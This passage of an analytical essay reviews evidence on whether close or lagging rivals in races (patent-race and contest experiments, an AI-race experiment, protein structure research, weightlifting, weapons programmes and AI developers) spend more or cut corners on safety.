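The design makes this failure hard to interpret. Zizzo's participants raced to be the first to win ten rounds, a version of the race for which Harris and Vickers had only partial proofs. The participants also had limited budgets, so someone who had spent heavily to take the lead may have had little left to defend it.

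### Races with a head start

Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, ran a simpler race with no budget limit. The first of two players to collect 16 points of knowledge wins a prize of 20, and players who tie at the finish share it. In each round, each player buys 0, 1 or 2 points, at a cost of 0, 0.2 or 0.8. If both buy something, each gets one extra point, representing what firms learn from each other's research.

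The 94 participants each played ten races against changing opponents and earned about 29 Canadian dollars on average, including 10 for attending. Some races started level, and in others one player had a head start of two or four points. Everyone played the unequal races both from ahead and from behind. Half the races were much shorter because they started eight points further along the course.

In equilibrium, investment falls as abruptly when a gap opens as it does in the patent races of Fudenberg and colleagues, on which the game is based. When the players are level, both buy two points in every round. At a gap of one, both randomise. Once the gap reaches two, the player behind quits and the leader buys one point at a time until the finish.

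Average effort followed the predicted order. In the long races, on the scale from 0 to 2, it was 1.65 for level players, 1.47 for leaders and 0.84 for laggards, and the ranking was the same in the short races. Players with a head start won about 95 percent of the time. But laggards did not quit when predicted, as the table shows. The spending figures are calculated from how often players chose each level of effort.

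| Gap at the start of the round | Leader buys 2 points | Laggard buys 2 points | Combined spending per round | Predicted spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (level) | 82% | 82% | about 1.35 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 73% | 61% | 1.16 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 44% | 47% | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 51% | 31% | 0.78 | 0.20 |

In theory, a gap of two reduces combined spending by almost 90 percent, but in the laboratory it reduced spending by about 14 percent. Laggards reliably gave up only when the gap was five or more, where they bought nothing 94 percent of the time.

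People who spend little tend to fall behind, so laggards might spend less because of the kind of people they are rather than because they are behind. Kassab and Xie partly deal with this by comparing each person's average effort when level, ahead and behind. The head starts offer a cleaner test, because the experimenters assigned them, and they show that starting closer together made people spend more. In the long races, pairs that started level lost 27 percent of the money they could have earned together, pairs with a gap of two lost 20 percent, and pairs with a gap of four lost 14 percent. In the short races the losses were 14, 10 and 6 percent. Nearly every race produced a winner, so most of this loss must have come from spending more than was needed to win the prize.

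Practice also made laggards quicker to quit. Their average effort fell from 1.10 in the first half to 0.95 in the second in sessions that began with long races, and from 0.97 to 0.59 in sessions that began with short ones. Because effort fell in both orders, race length cannot explain the drop. Even so, only 62 percent of all choices fitted the equilibrium.

### One round behind

In the best-of-three contest solved earlier, a player who loses the first round should cut its stake by more than two thirds. *Best-of-Three Contest Experiments* (Mago, Sheremeta and Yates, 2012) reports on 108 students who played such contests for a prize of 100 francs, an experimental currency worth 25 to the dollar. Each student played 20 contests and was paid for two, chosen at random. The students earned about $20 on average, including a $15 starting sum and a separate lottery task.

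One group played the contest solved earlier. A second group also received 25 francs for each round won, and a third received the same bonus in a contest where luck mattered more. The third version was a check on the players' psychology, because its second round was equally valuable to the leader and the laggard. If leaders still bid more there, confidence would be a likelier reason than incentives.

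Bids were highest at 1–1, as the theory predicts. At 1–0, leaders outbid laggards in the first two versions, but by less than the theory predicts. Leaders bid an average of 28.5 francs and laggards 23.5 in one version, and 37.0 and 28.1 in the other. The predicted ratios were three to one without the bonus and five to three with it. A bigger problem for the theory is that players who had just lost a round did not cut their bids. Winners and losers both bid more in the second round than in the first, which looks a lot like the rise in spending that Zizzo could not explain.

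In the third version, leaders and laggards bid almost the same, 24.4 and 23.3 francs. Winning the second round also didn't lead players to bid significantly more in the third. So the laggard's lower bid in the other versions seems to be a response to incentives rather than discouragement. Mago and colleagues cite a tennis study by Malueg and Yates that reached the same conclusion from matches between equally skilled players, although it used match results because nobody could measure how hard the players tried.

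This may not carry over to races that test ability. A research team that falls behind may conclude that its rival is better, whereas a player who loses a lottery learns nothing about their own ability. Descamps, Ke and Page (2022) studied best-of-three contests in which players performed a real task, and note that earlier studies differ on whether early success leads to later success.

### Why laggards keep spending

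People in contest experiments nearly always spend more than predicted. In the three versions of the best-of-three contest, players spent an average of 61, 76 and 58 francs in total, compared with predictions of 32, 51 and 21. Spending fell with practice but was still well above the prediction in the last five contests. In a 2018 review of the wider literature, Sheremeta found that the discouragement effect generally appears in the laboratory despite this overspending.

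One explanation is that people enjoy winning. That would raise everybody's bids and weaken the discouragement effect, because a laggard who wins a round gets the pleasure at once, whatever happens afterwards. If winning any round of the basic contest felt as good as receiving 50 francs, the laggard's predicted bid at 1–0 would rise from 33 to 78 percent of the leader's, and each player's predicted total spending would rise from 32 to 68 francs. Both new figures are much closer to what the students did. This does not prove that pleasure was the cause, since the 50 francs is a guess chosen to fit the students' behavior.

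Mago and colleagues discuss several other possible explanations. Players may overestimate small chances of winning, care more about beating their opponent than about the money, or simply make mistakes. They may also feel committed by what they have already spent, which would help explain why bids rise as a contest goes on, even for players who have fallen behind.

Mistakes seem to matter in endless races too. Participants in the experiment by Breitmoser and colleagues responded far less to small changes in the parameters than the theory predicts, and in most versions of the game one player became an entrenched leader. Their behaviour fitted a modified equilibrium in which players tend to choose better moves but not always the best one. In this equilibrium, laggards sometimes invest when quitting would earn them more, and leaders have to allow for this.

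Learning from a rival might be another reason to stay in the race. Participants in Kassab and Xie's races spent noticeably more after a round in which both players had received the extra knowledge point, which the two researchers interpreted as an incentive effect. But players got the extra point only if both had invested in that round. People who were already investing were probably going to continue anyway, so the extra point may have had little effect.

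These differences in design make it hard to say exactly why Zizzo's results fit the theory so much less well than Kassab and Xie's. Kassab and Xie's game was easier to work out because it involved no luck, both players could see each other's past choices and scores, and the best move depended only on the gap. Zizzo's participants also had to deal with random breakthroughs and a budget. If the discouragement effect depends on people seeing clearly that they are beaten, it should be weaker in a race where progress is uncertain or secret. But none of these experiments varied secrecy, and the players never doubted that the goal could be reached, so the experiments do not test the encouragement effect in the model of Bimpikis and colleagues.

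Two other experiments, which Kassab and Xie summarise, show that the response to a gap also depends on what else is at stake. In 2018, Aghion and three other economists tested the theory of step-by-step innovation in a laboratory. Stronger competition made players who were level invest more and laggards invest less, as the earlier study of British patents had suggested. The experimenters controlled the strength of competition, so the result is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of industries.

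In 2005, Silipo let players choose between researching together and researching alone. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than players who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. The greater cooperation between level players is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's claim that a leader is most willing to slow down for a rival close behind. The later breakdown suggests that cooperation may not last in races that end in a single prize, a feature Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model does not have.

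### Evidence from firms

Economists have done little to test race models on actual firms. IPdigIT's *Patent races pros and cons* (2014), a post on an academic blog about intellectual property, says this shortage makes it hard to tell whether the models' predictions are false. The results of the few existing studies conflict with each other and with those of laboratory experiments.

Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, followed makers of computer disk drives from 1971 to 1988. The industry was convenient to study because firms competed largely on one measurable quantity, the amount of data a drive could store in a given area. Firms behind the leader were the most likely to improve their drives, which is the opposite of what the tug-of-war model predicts. But Lerner didn't observe how much firms invested, and a firm that is catching up may advance faster while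 spending less because it can copy ideas that the leader had to discover. The disk drive race also had no finish line, and in Hörner's model of such races a firm that is behind can have good reason to invest heavily.

Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing to Invest?*, used large drug companies' internal records of spending on individual research programmes, which come closer to the right data for this question. They found little sign that companies raised or cut their spending in response to rivals' investments. Spending depended more on a company's own expertise, the cost of changing direction and the scientific opportunities in the field.

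This is probably the best field evidence against a strong racing effect, though drug research may not be much of a race. Several companies can sell competing medicines for the same disease, and one company's discovery often helps the others. Also, no experimenter assigned the gaps between companies. When a scientific advance opens up a new class of drugs, every company has a reason to spend more at the same time, whoever is ahead. Such changes could hide a response to rivals or be mistaken for one.

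The study of British patents by Aghion and colleagues avoids part of this problem by using changes in government policy, but those policies changed the strength of competition and affected the gap only indirectly. A convincing field test would need an event that moved one firm closer to its rival without changing the technology or the market. A leak of research results might allow such a test of spending, if researchers could see both firms' budgets before and after it.

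So far, the evidence that close rivals spend more comes mainly from students playing for small sums. I trust the direction of the effect more than its size. A large gap discourages people, but a small one discourages them much less than equilibrium models predict, so a government should not count on a modest lead to make a rival give up. The players could choose only how much effort to make and had no faster, less safe way to finish, so those who refused to quit could waste their own money but could not endanger anyone else.

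## Whether close rivals or lagging rivals cut corners

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online, and each person ran a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved the company one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever had gone further won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

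Unsafe development also paid slightly more in each round, but it exposed the winner to the risk of a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk, and one player's setback never cost the other anything. The experiment therefore tests whether people will risk their own money to win, not whether they will endanger everyone.

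These rules make cutting corners very tempting in a close race because any lead wins the whole prize, as in the most decisive version of Armstrong and colleagues' model. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, the average length, and the maximum risk is 90 percent. Two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. If one of them switches to Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step and can expect about 99 units, after allowing for a 10 percent risk of a setback.

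### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent. Their willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, did not predict how they played. Fernández Domingos and Han later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent because players were not behaving as the original model had predicted. That group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time.

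The findings about rivals and position come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 players in 172 pairs, which looked for patterns the researchers had not predicted. The clearest pattern was that players tended to copy their rival's last move. In a regression that adds up the effects of both players' last moves and the gap between the players, a rival's Unsafe move multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by 2.4 (a coefficient of 0.86). A player who would otherwise be equally likely to choose either option would choose Unsafe 70 percent of the time after the rival did.

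The effect of the gap is much less clear. In the same regression, a player who is further ahead is slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, but the coefficient of 0.11 per step is not significant at the 5 percent level. The result in the paper's title appears only in regressions where the effect of the gap can depend on what both players did in the previous round. The table shows that effect in the fullest regression, which also controls for each player's first move. Its last three rows are sums of the published coefficients.

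| Previous round | Coefficient for each extra step ahead | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both players chose Safe | −0.30 | −26% |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | −0.08 | −7% |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | +0.17 | +19% |
| Both players chose Unsafe | +0.21 | +23% |

The first coefficient is only just significant (p = 0.048), and not significant if the regression leaves out the first move (p = 0.11). After choosing Unsafe, players who were further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. Players chose Unsafe in 58 percent of all decisions, so the situation in the first row was not the usual one.

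Another analysis in the paper allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. The coefficient for a rival's Unsafe move falls to 0.28, from 0.61 in the fullest regression above. Both this coefficient and the effect of the gap after two Safe moves narrowly miss significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect pairs in which both players happened to be reckless.

On the other hand, the regressions may understate how much falling behind matters. Unsafe moves are faster, so players who prefer them tend to be in front, which could hide extra risk-taking by players who fall behind. Kassab and Xie avoided this problem in their patent races by giving some players a head start, which Fernández Domingos and Han did not do.

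The regressions also cannot show whether players are most reckless when tied, because a straight line fitted to the gap can show a difference between leaders and laggards but not a peak at a tie. Such a peak is quite possible, given how much a single Unsafe move is worth in a tied race.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. Two of its four strategies copy the rival's last move, one always chooses Safe, and one always chooses Unsafe. None of them responds directly to the gap, but the model roughly reproduces the differences between the three groups if players also behave quite randomly. Imitation and randomness could therefore explain much of the result, even if players had no fear of falling behind.

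### Scientists racing to publish

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) provides better evidence that rivalry lowers quality in real work. It studies structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and compete to publish them first. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which checks each structure against the experimental data and scores its quality. The archive also records when a team collected its data and when it submitted the finished structure.

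Hill and Stein used the known characteristics of each protein to predict how many citations its structure would attract. They compared promising proteins, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unpromising ones at the 10th. Teams raced each other on about 6 percent of the unpromising proteins, and the share was nearly four percentage points higher for the promising ones. Teams finished the promising structures about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

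Any extra difficulty of working on promising proteins seems to explain little of the drop in quality. Adjusting for protein size, a good guide to difficulty, reduced the effect by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also looked at structural-genomics groups, which receive public money to map many different proteins and publish papers on fewer than one in five of their structures. These groups have less reason to race, and the quality of their work fell much less as proteins became more promising. The difference between these groups and other teams suggests that competition lowers the quality of promising structures by about 0.4 standard deviations and shortens the work by about four months.

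The most direct comparison is less convincing, because structures that were in a race were not significantly worse than the others. Hill and Stein point out that their records identify only races in which both teams got close to publishing, while scientists respond to the rivals they expect. In a survey experiment, they randomly varied how competitive a hypothetical project appeared. Researchers who thought it was very competitive planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

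The biologists hurried even though coming second was far from ruinous. An earlier paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. Other researchers later made up most of the quality lost to haste by solving the same structures again, at an estimated cost of $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. Redoing the work could not repair a disaster caused by a dangerous technology.

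These scientists usually cannot see how far their rivals have got, so the data show the effect of having a rival rather than the effect of the gap. But closeness does play a part in the model that Hill and Stein use to explain the haste. A scientist chooses how long to work on a project, m. Longer work improves its quality, Q(m), but gives a rival more time to publish first. The scientist thinks there is a probability g that a rival exists, and that the rival started at most Δ years before or after. If the first to publish receives credit W and the second receives L, the best time to stop is when

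Q′(m)/Q(m) = r + g(W − L) / (2Δ[(1 − g/2)W + (g/2)L])

The left-hand side is the proportional gain in quality from working slightly longer. The right-hand side is the loss from delay, made up of the discount rate r and the risk of losing credit to the rival. That risk is greater when Δ is small, because a short delay is then more likely to change who finishes first.

For illustration, suppose that quality after m years is 1 − e^(−m), the discount rate is 5 percent, there is an even chance of a rival, and the second to publish gets half as much credit as the first.

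| Possible difference in starting times | Time spent on the project | Quality, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 3.0 years | 95% |
| Up to 2 years | 2.2 years | 89% |
| Up to 9 months | 1.6 years | 81% |

This is the argument that a close race is the least safe, applied to people who can only guess how far along their rival is. Hill and Stein test whether competition lowers quality, but not whether it lowers quality more when rivals start closer together.

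### Weightlifters behind the leader

*Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) studies 3,763 weightlifters at Olympic Games and at World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Lifters get three attempts at each of two lifts, and their score is the sum of their best successful attempt at each. Before each attempt, they announce the weight they will try, knowing exactly where they rank. A heavier weight is riskier because it counts for more but is harder to lift.

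Genakos and Pagliero compared the weights the same weightlifter announced at different points in the same competition. A lifter in sixth place announced about 1.8 kilograms more than when in first, half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Further down the ranking, lifters became more cautious again, and from about 17th place they took no more risk than a leader. The biggest changes between neighbouring ranks were from first to second, where a lifter loses the gold medal position, and from third to fourth, where a lifter drops out of the medals.

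Stafford and colleagues expect this pattern in races for dangerous technologies, but the effect among the lifters is modest. Each extra kilogram lowers the chance of a successful lift by about 1.2 percentage points, so moving from first to sixth lowers a lifter's chance by roughly two points.

Lifters' choices also depended on how close their nearest rivals were. Most lifters had close rivals both above and below them. Compared with these, lifters announced 1.2 kilograms more if only the rival above was close, because they had a place to gain and little to lose, and 1.2 kilograms less if only the rival below was close. Lifters also took more risk when more than half of the field was within 10 kilograms of them, which supports the view that close competition encourages risk.

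At any given weight, a weightlifter was at least 10 percent more likely to succeed when in sixth place than when in first. Genakos and Pagliero think leaders perform worse because of pressure, since the results changed little when they accounted for tiredness. If engineers react to pressure the same way, the leader in a technology race could have more accidents without deciding to take more risk.

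A failed lift doesn't harm the other athletes, though, and many of them benefit from it. The results are weak evidence of whether a lagging rival would gamble if failure would ruin everyone.

### Weapons races and mistaken beliefs

Weapons races involve shared dangers, and theorists often use them as illustrations. In several of these races, one side badly misjudged the gap between the rivals.

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the American atomic bomb project put development ahead of safety partly because of uncertainty about German progress. In late 1944, American investigators found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first nuclear test followed in July. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt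 in 1939 that a bomb might be possible, later said that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

The Manhattan Project did not slow down when the United States discovered that it was far ahead of Germany. This looks like evidence against the idea that a large lead makes the leader more careful, but there are other explanations. The country was still at war with Japan, it had already spent a great deal on the bomb, and some officials were thinking about the Soviet Union. The physicists had also concluded that the bomb was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, so they may have seen little reason to wait.

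After the United States officially renounced biological weapons in 1969, Soviet biologists still raced against it. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that these biologists said the possibility of the United States catching up encouraged them to favour performance over safety. This case suggests that fear of a rival can make a leader take risks even when the rival is not close.

Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, it seemed to be in a close race with the United States. Its chief rocket designer, Sergei Korolev, had planned to launch a large scientific satellite. When that satellite fell behind schedule, he launched a much simpler one because he was afraid the Americans would be first. The close race led to haste, but also to a less ambitious technology, which is not necessarily more dangerous.

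The United States increased its effort in response to Sputnik and set up its space agency, NASA, within a year. The country's first attempt to launch a satellite, in December 1957, ended with the rocket exploding on the launch pad. Rockets of the time often failed, so the explosion may not have been the result of cutting corners to catch up.

After Sputnik, many American politicians also believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960, and the United States built missiles faster in response to the supposed Soviet lead. But in September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States, and the Americans were in fact ahead.

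A year later, the Soviet Union, the real laggard, took a large gamble by secretly sending nuclear missiles to Cuba. Historians disagree about how much it was trying to make up for the American lead and how much it was trying to protect Cuba from invasion. If the American lead was the main reason, this is a good example of the dangerous laggard that Stafford and colleagues describe.

Examples like these can show that a mechanism is possible, but they cannot test a model. Someone who thinks close races are the most dangerous can point to Korolev's haste, and someone more worried about laggards can point to Cuba. Nobody measured enmity or decisiveness at the time, so a theorist can choose values afterwards that make either model fit. People are also more likely to remember races that nearly ended in catastrophe than ones that ended quietly. A fair test would start with a list of races chosen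 by a fixed rule. For each race, researchers would record what each side believed about the gap and how much risk it took, before considering how the race ended. There may be too few well-documented races to do this.

### An experiment that could separate the views

The evidence on weightlifters mainly supports the view that rivals who are behind but close enough to catch up take the most risk, and the AI race experiment weakly supports it too. The evidence on structural biologists fits the view that close rivals cut corners, provided that scientists feel an unseen rival is close. The evidence on weapons races does not clearly favour either view.

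An experiment could compare the two views by giving players random head starts. Winning might pay £10, while a disaster would wipe out both players' earnings. Losing would pay £9 in some races, to make enmity low, and £2 in others, to make it high. Each pair would play under two sets of rules.

One set would follow Armstrong and colleagues. Each player would choose a safety level once, and the better performer would win. Evenly matched players should then take the most risk, whether the loser receives £9 or £2.

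The other set would follow Stafford and colleagues, with players deciding in each round whether to deploy their technology or wait for it to become safer. Suppose that each attempt has a 30 percent chance of ending the race. For a laggard, this includes a 10 percent chance of disaster, but for level players it includes only a 1 percent chance. A leader whose rival waits will eventually win safely. The theory then makes these predictions:

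| Payment for losing | Laggard | Level players | More dangerous position |
|---|---|---|---|
| £9 | waits | deploy, with a 1% risk per attempt | level |
| £2 | deploys, with a 10% risk per attempt | deploy, with a 1% risk per attempt | gap |

If players behaved as the models predict under both sets of rules, the remaining question would be which rules are more like the race to build AI, and this kind of experiment could not answer it. But if laggards gambled even when losing paid £9, perhaps because they hated to lose, holding a rival back would be more dangerous than either model implies.

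The experimenters could also show some pairs the exact gap and give others only a rough estimate, to learn whether people who are unsure of the gap behave as if they were level, behind or ahead. This would be useful because governments in the weapons races acted on estimates that were sometimes wrong by years.

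## How close AI developers are and how they respond to one another

Governments in the weapons races had to guess how far ahead their rivals were. AI companies know more, because they sell most of their models and anyone can test a rival's model soon after its release. They still can't be sure of the gap, because different tests put different companies in front and outsiders rarely know how good a company's unreleased models are.

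### The gap between the leading American companies

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is a little over four months of progress at that rate.

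OpenAI closed most of that gap in about a week, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) puts both models at the top of the index. Hong also tested them on Epoch's real work, and neither met the standard that Epoch expects of its own employees.

Google is also close to the lead. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, just ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon had ranked first on the same index in late October, when only selected users could try it.

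The ranking of models also depends on the kind of work. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than the older Fable 5.1 overall and in mathematics, but three points lower in software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test of commercially valuable tasks, such as chip design and finance, but rated it poor at software engineering.

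Small leads on these indices are uncertain. Epoch estimates only a 72 percent chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra's score is 166 in Lee's analysis but 169 in the November newsletter, a difference equal to about two and a half months of progress.

Whether a four-month lead counts as close depends on decisiveness. At 0.075 per month, the value in Gan's calibration, a company with that lead would gain 97 percent as much from an extra month of progress as it would if it were tied with its rival. At 0.5 per month, it would gain only 38 percent as much.

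### The gap between the United States and China

Some estimates of how far China trails the US in AI are in months, and others compare scores as percentages. The estimates in months include those of Epoch AI and two government bodies. The government bodies are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose findings appear in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 465*. The percentage comparisons include Stanford University's AI Index, covered by Caixin Global (2026); a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate in ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026); and a figure in the state-owned newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

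| What the estimate compares | Date | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and American models | since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models | April 2026 | about 8 months | Digital Watch |
| Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, on hacking tasks | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | Clark |
| Top Chinese and American models | published April 2026 | 2.7% | Caixin Global |
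| Chinese and American models | June 2026 | 6% | ChinaTechNews.com |
| Top Chinese and American models | October 2026 | about 3% | China Daily |

The percentages are a poor measure of how far apart developers are in time, because the zero point of Epoch's index is arbitrary. On that index, three percent of the top score is about five points, or four and a half months. If Epoch added 100 to every score, the same gap would shrink to 1.9 percent but still represent four and a half months.

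Measuring the gap in months is also a problem, because a company's best score jumps when it releases a new model. Suppose the leader released a model scoring 160 in January and one scoring 168 in April, and a rival reaches 164 in July. The rival is six months behind if measured from the first model and three months behind if measured from the second. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 therefore prefers to fit a smooth line through each side's releases and compare the lines.

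The estimated gap between models depends on the method used to measure it. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It also puts the average gap at eight points, which would be almost seven months of progress at the longer-run rate of 14 points a year.

The two countries are much further apart in resources. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap between models could reach nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs).

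An American company thinking of slowing down also has to consider more than one Chinese rival. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies but describes a changing group of dozens in China. Most of the models of pacing have only two players.

### Models that companies have not released

All these figures compare models that outsiders can use, but a race depends on the best systems each company has, including those it has not released.

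There is little public evidence of how large that hidden lead is. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that an outside research group used an unreleased Anthropic model in early November to prove a quantum computing conjecture from 2008. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 two days after the report. If that was the same model, it was only days or weeks ahead of what customers could buy, but Anthropic could also have had a stronger model that it did not release.

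Companies finish models before they release them, so comparing released models can misstate who is ahead. Suppose two companies' released models are equally capable, but one company released its model two months after finishing it and the other waited six. The second company is then four months ahead. If it spent those extra months on safety tests, the testing would make it look less advanced than it is. A researcher who compared public rankings with testing times could wrongly conclude that falling behind makes companies more careful.

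### What spending shows

AI companies are spending more almost regardless of their position in the race. Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google had recently taken the lead with Gemini 3, planned in February 2026 to spend $175 billion to $185 billion on capital investment that year, up from about $91 billion in 2025. Meta, which was well behind, planned to spend $115 billion to $135 billion, up from about $72 billion. These totals include data centres for other products and for cloud customers, so they overstate what the companies invest in the race.

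OpenAI and Anthropic rely more on outside investors. In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The Stanford index puts private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion.

Such numbers do not prove that close rivals spend more, because spending would also rise if AI became more profitable, chips improved or investors became more optimistic, even with no change in the gap. Companies also order chips and data centres long before they can use them, so this quarter's new capacity reflects what managers believed about their rivals a year or more ago.

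The timing of the growth does not fit the tug-of-war model well. New computing capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when no rival matched OpenAI's GPT-4. Since 2024, with several companies close together, it has grown about 2.5-fold a year. The total is much larger now, so slower percentage growth still means far more spending. The rush in 2023 could reflect the encouragement effect, since OpenAI had just shown that a chatbot could attract a huge market.

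A better test would compare each company's spending with its own earlier plans, before and after its position changed.

### When a rival suddenly looked close

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that scored close to OpenAI's best on many tests. A week later, American technology stocks lost about $1 trillion in value, a fall that Gul also mentions. Many investors feared that cheap models would reduce demand for chips.

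American AI companies did not cut their spending after DeepSeek released R1. Microsoft kept to its plan, announced in early January, to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a data-centre project of up to $500 billion, the day after R1 came out, so they must have planned it earlier. Alphabet announced a large increase in early February. None of this shows that DeepSeek made the companies spend more.

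The effect on release dates is almost as hard to establish. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released its o3-mini model on 31 January, but it had said in December that the model would arrive around then.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess new models. One person who had tested GPT-4 said the company had allowed six months for that model. The newspaper's sources blamed competition, while OpenAI said automated tests had made the work faster, and both may be right. The report does not show whether OpenAI was reacting to DeepSeek, to its American rivals or to the general pace of the industry.

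Google's release of Gemini 3 in November 2025 alarmed OpenAI. In early December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, according to *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Information*. He told them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponed work on advertising, shopping and health products. This shifted effort within the company, so it might not show up in total spending.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that executives had turned down requests from some employees for more time to improve the model. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, said the code red had helped but was not the reason for the release date. The episode supports the view that a company hurries when a rival catches up or pulls ahead. It is weak evidence that OpenAI gave up safety to do so, because the employees reportedly wanted time to make the product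 better, not to run more safety tests.

Google had been the laggard three years earlier, after the launch of ChatGPT. *Bloomberg* reported in 2023 that the head of Google's AI governance team had overruled a risk assessment by team members who thought the Bard chatbot was not ready. She said the decision had not been hers alone. If the report is accurate, the decision was closer to the laggard's gamble in Stafford and colleagues' model, though a poor chatbot could do far less harm than the disasters they consider.

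In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models at one kind of coding. It also ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a broader test and cost 40 percent less. Within eleven days, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi was well behind the newest American models on hacking tasks. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the Council's senior fellow Chris McGuire made a more modest claim than Axios, that Kimi was probably the most capable Chinese model. A company that reacted to the first headlines would have been responding to a smaller gap than later tests found.

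In late 2026, the best-documented way AI developers responded to a rival was through price. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 at 20 percent below the price of GPT-6 Astra, during what *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) describes as a price war. Fable 5.2 cost $8 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of input and $40 per million tokens of output (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026). About a week later, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price.

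If the price war keeps profits low, it gives evenly matched companies more reason to pull ahead. This is the escape-competition effect that Aghion and colleagues described. But matching prices don't prove that profits are low, because the cost of running the models may have fallen too.

### Safety policies that mention rivals

The leading companies publish policies on how they will handle dangerous capabilities. Several versions have made safety measures depend on what rivals do.

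OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

That last promise is weaker than it sounds, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a close race, the leader is more careful than the laggard but both can take very large risks. OpenAI's condition that an adjustment must not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm does more to prevent that outcome, provided the company judges the risk correctly.

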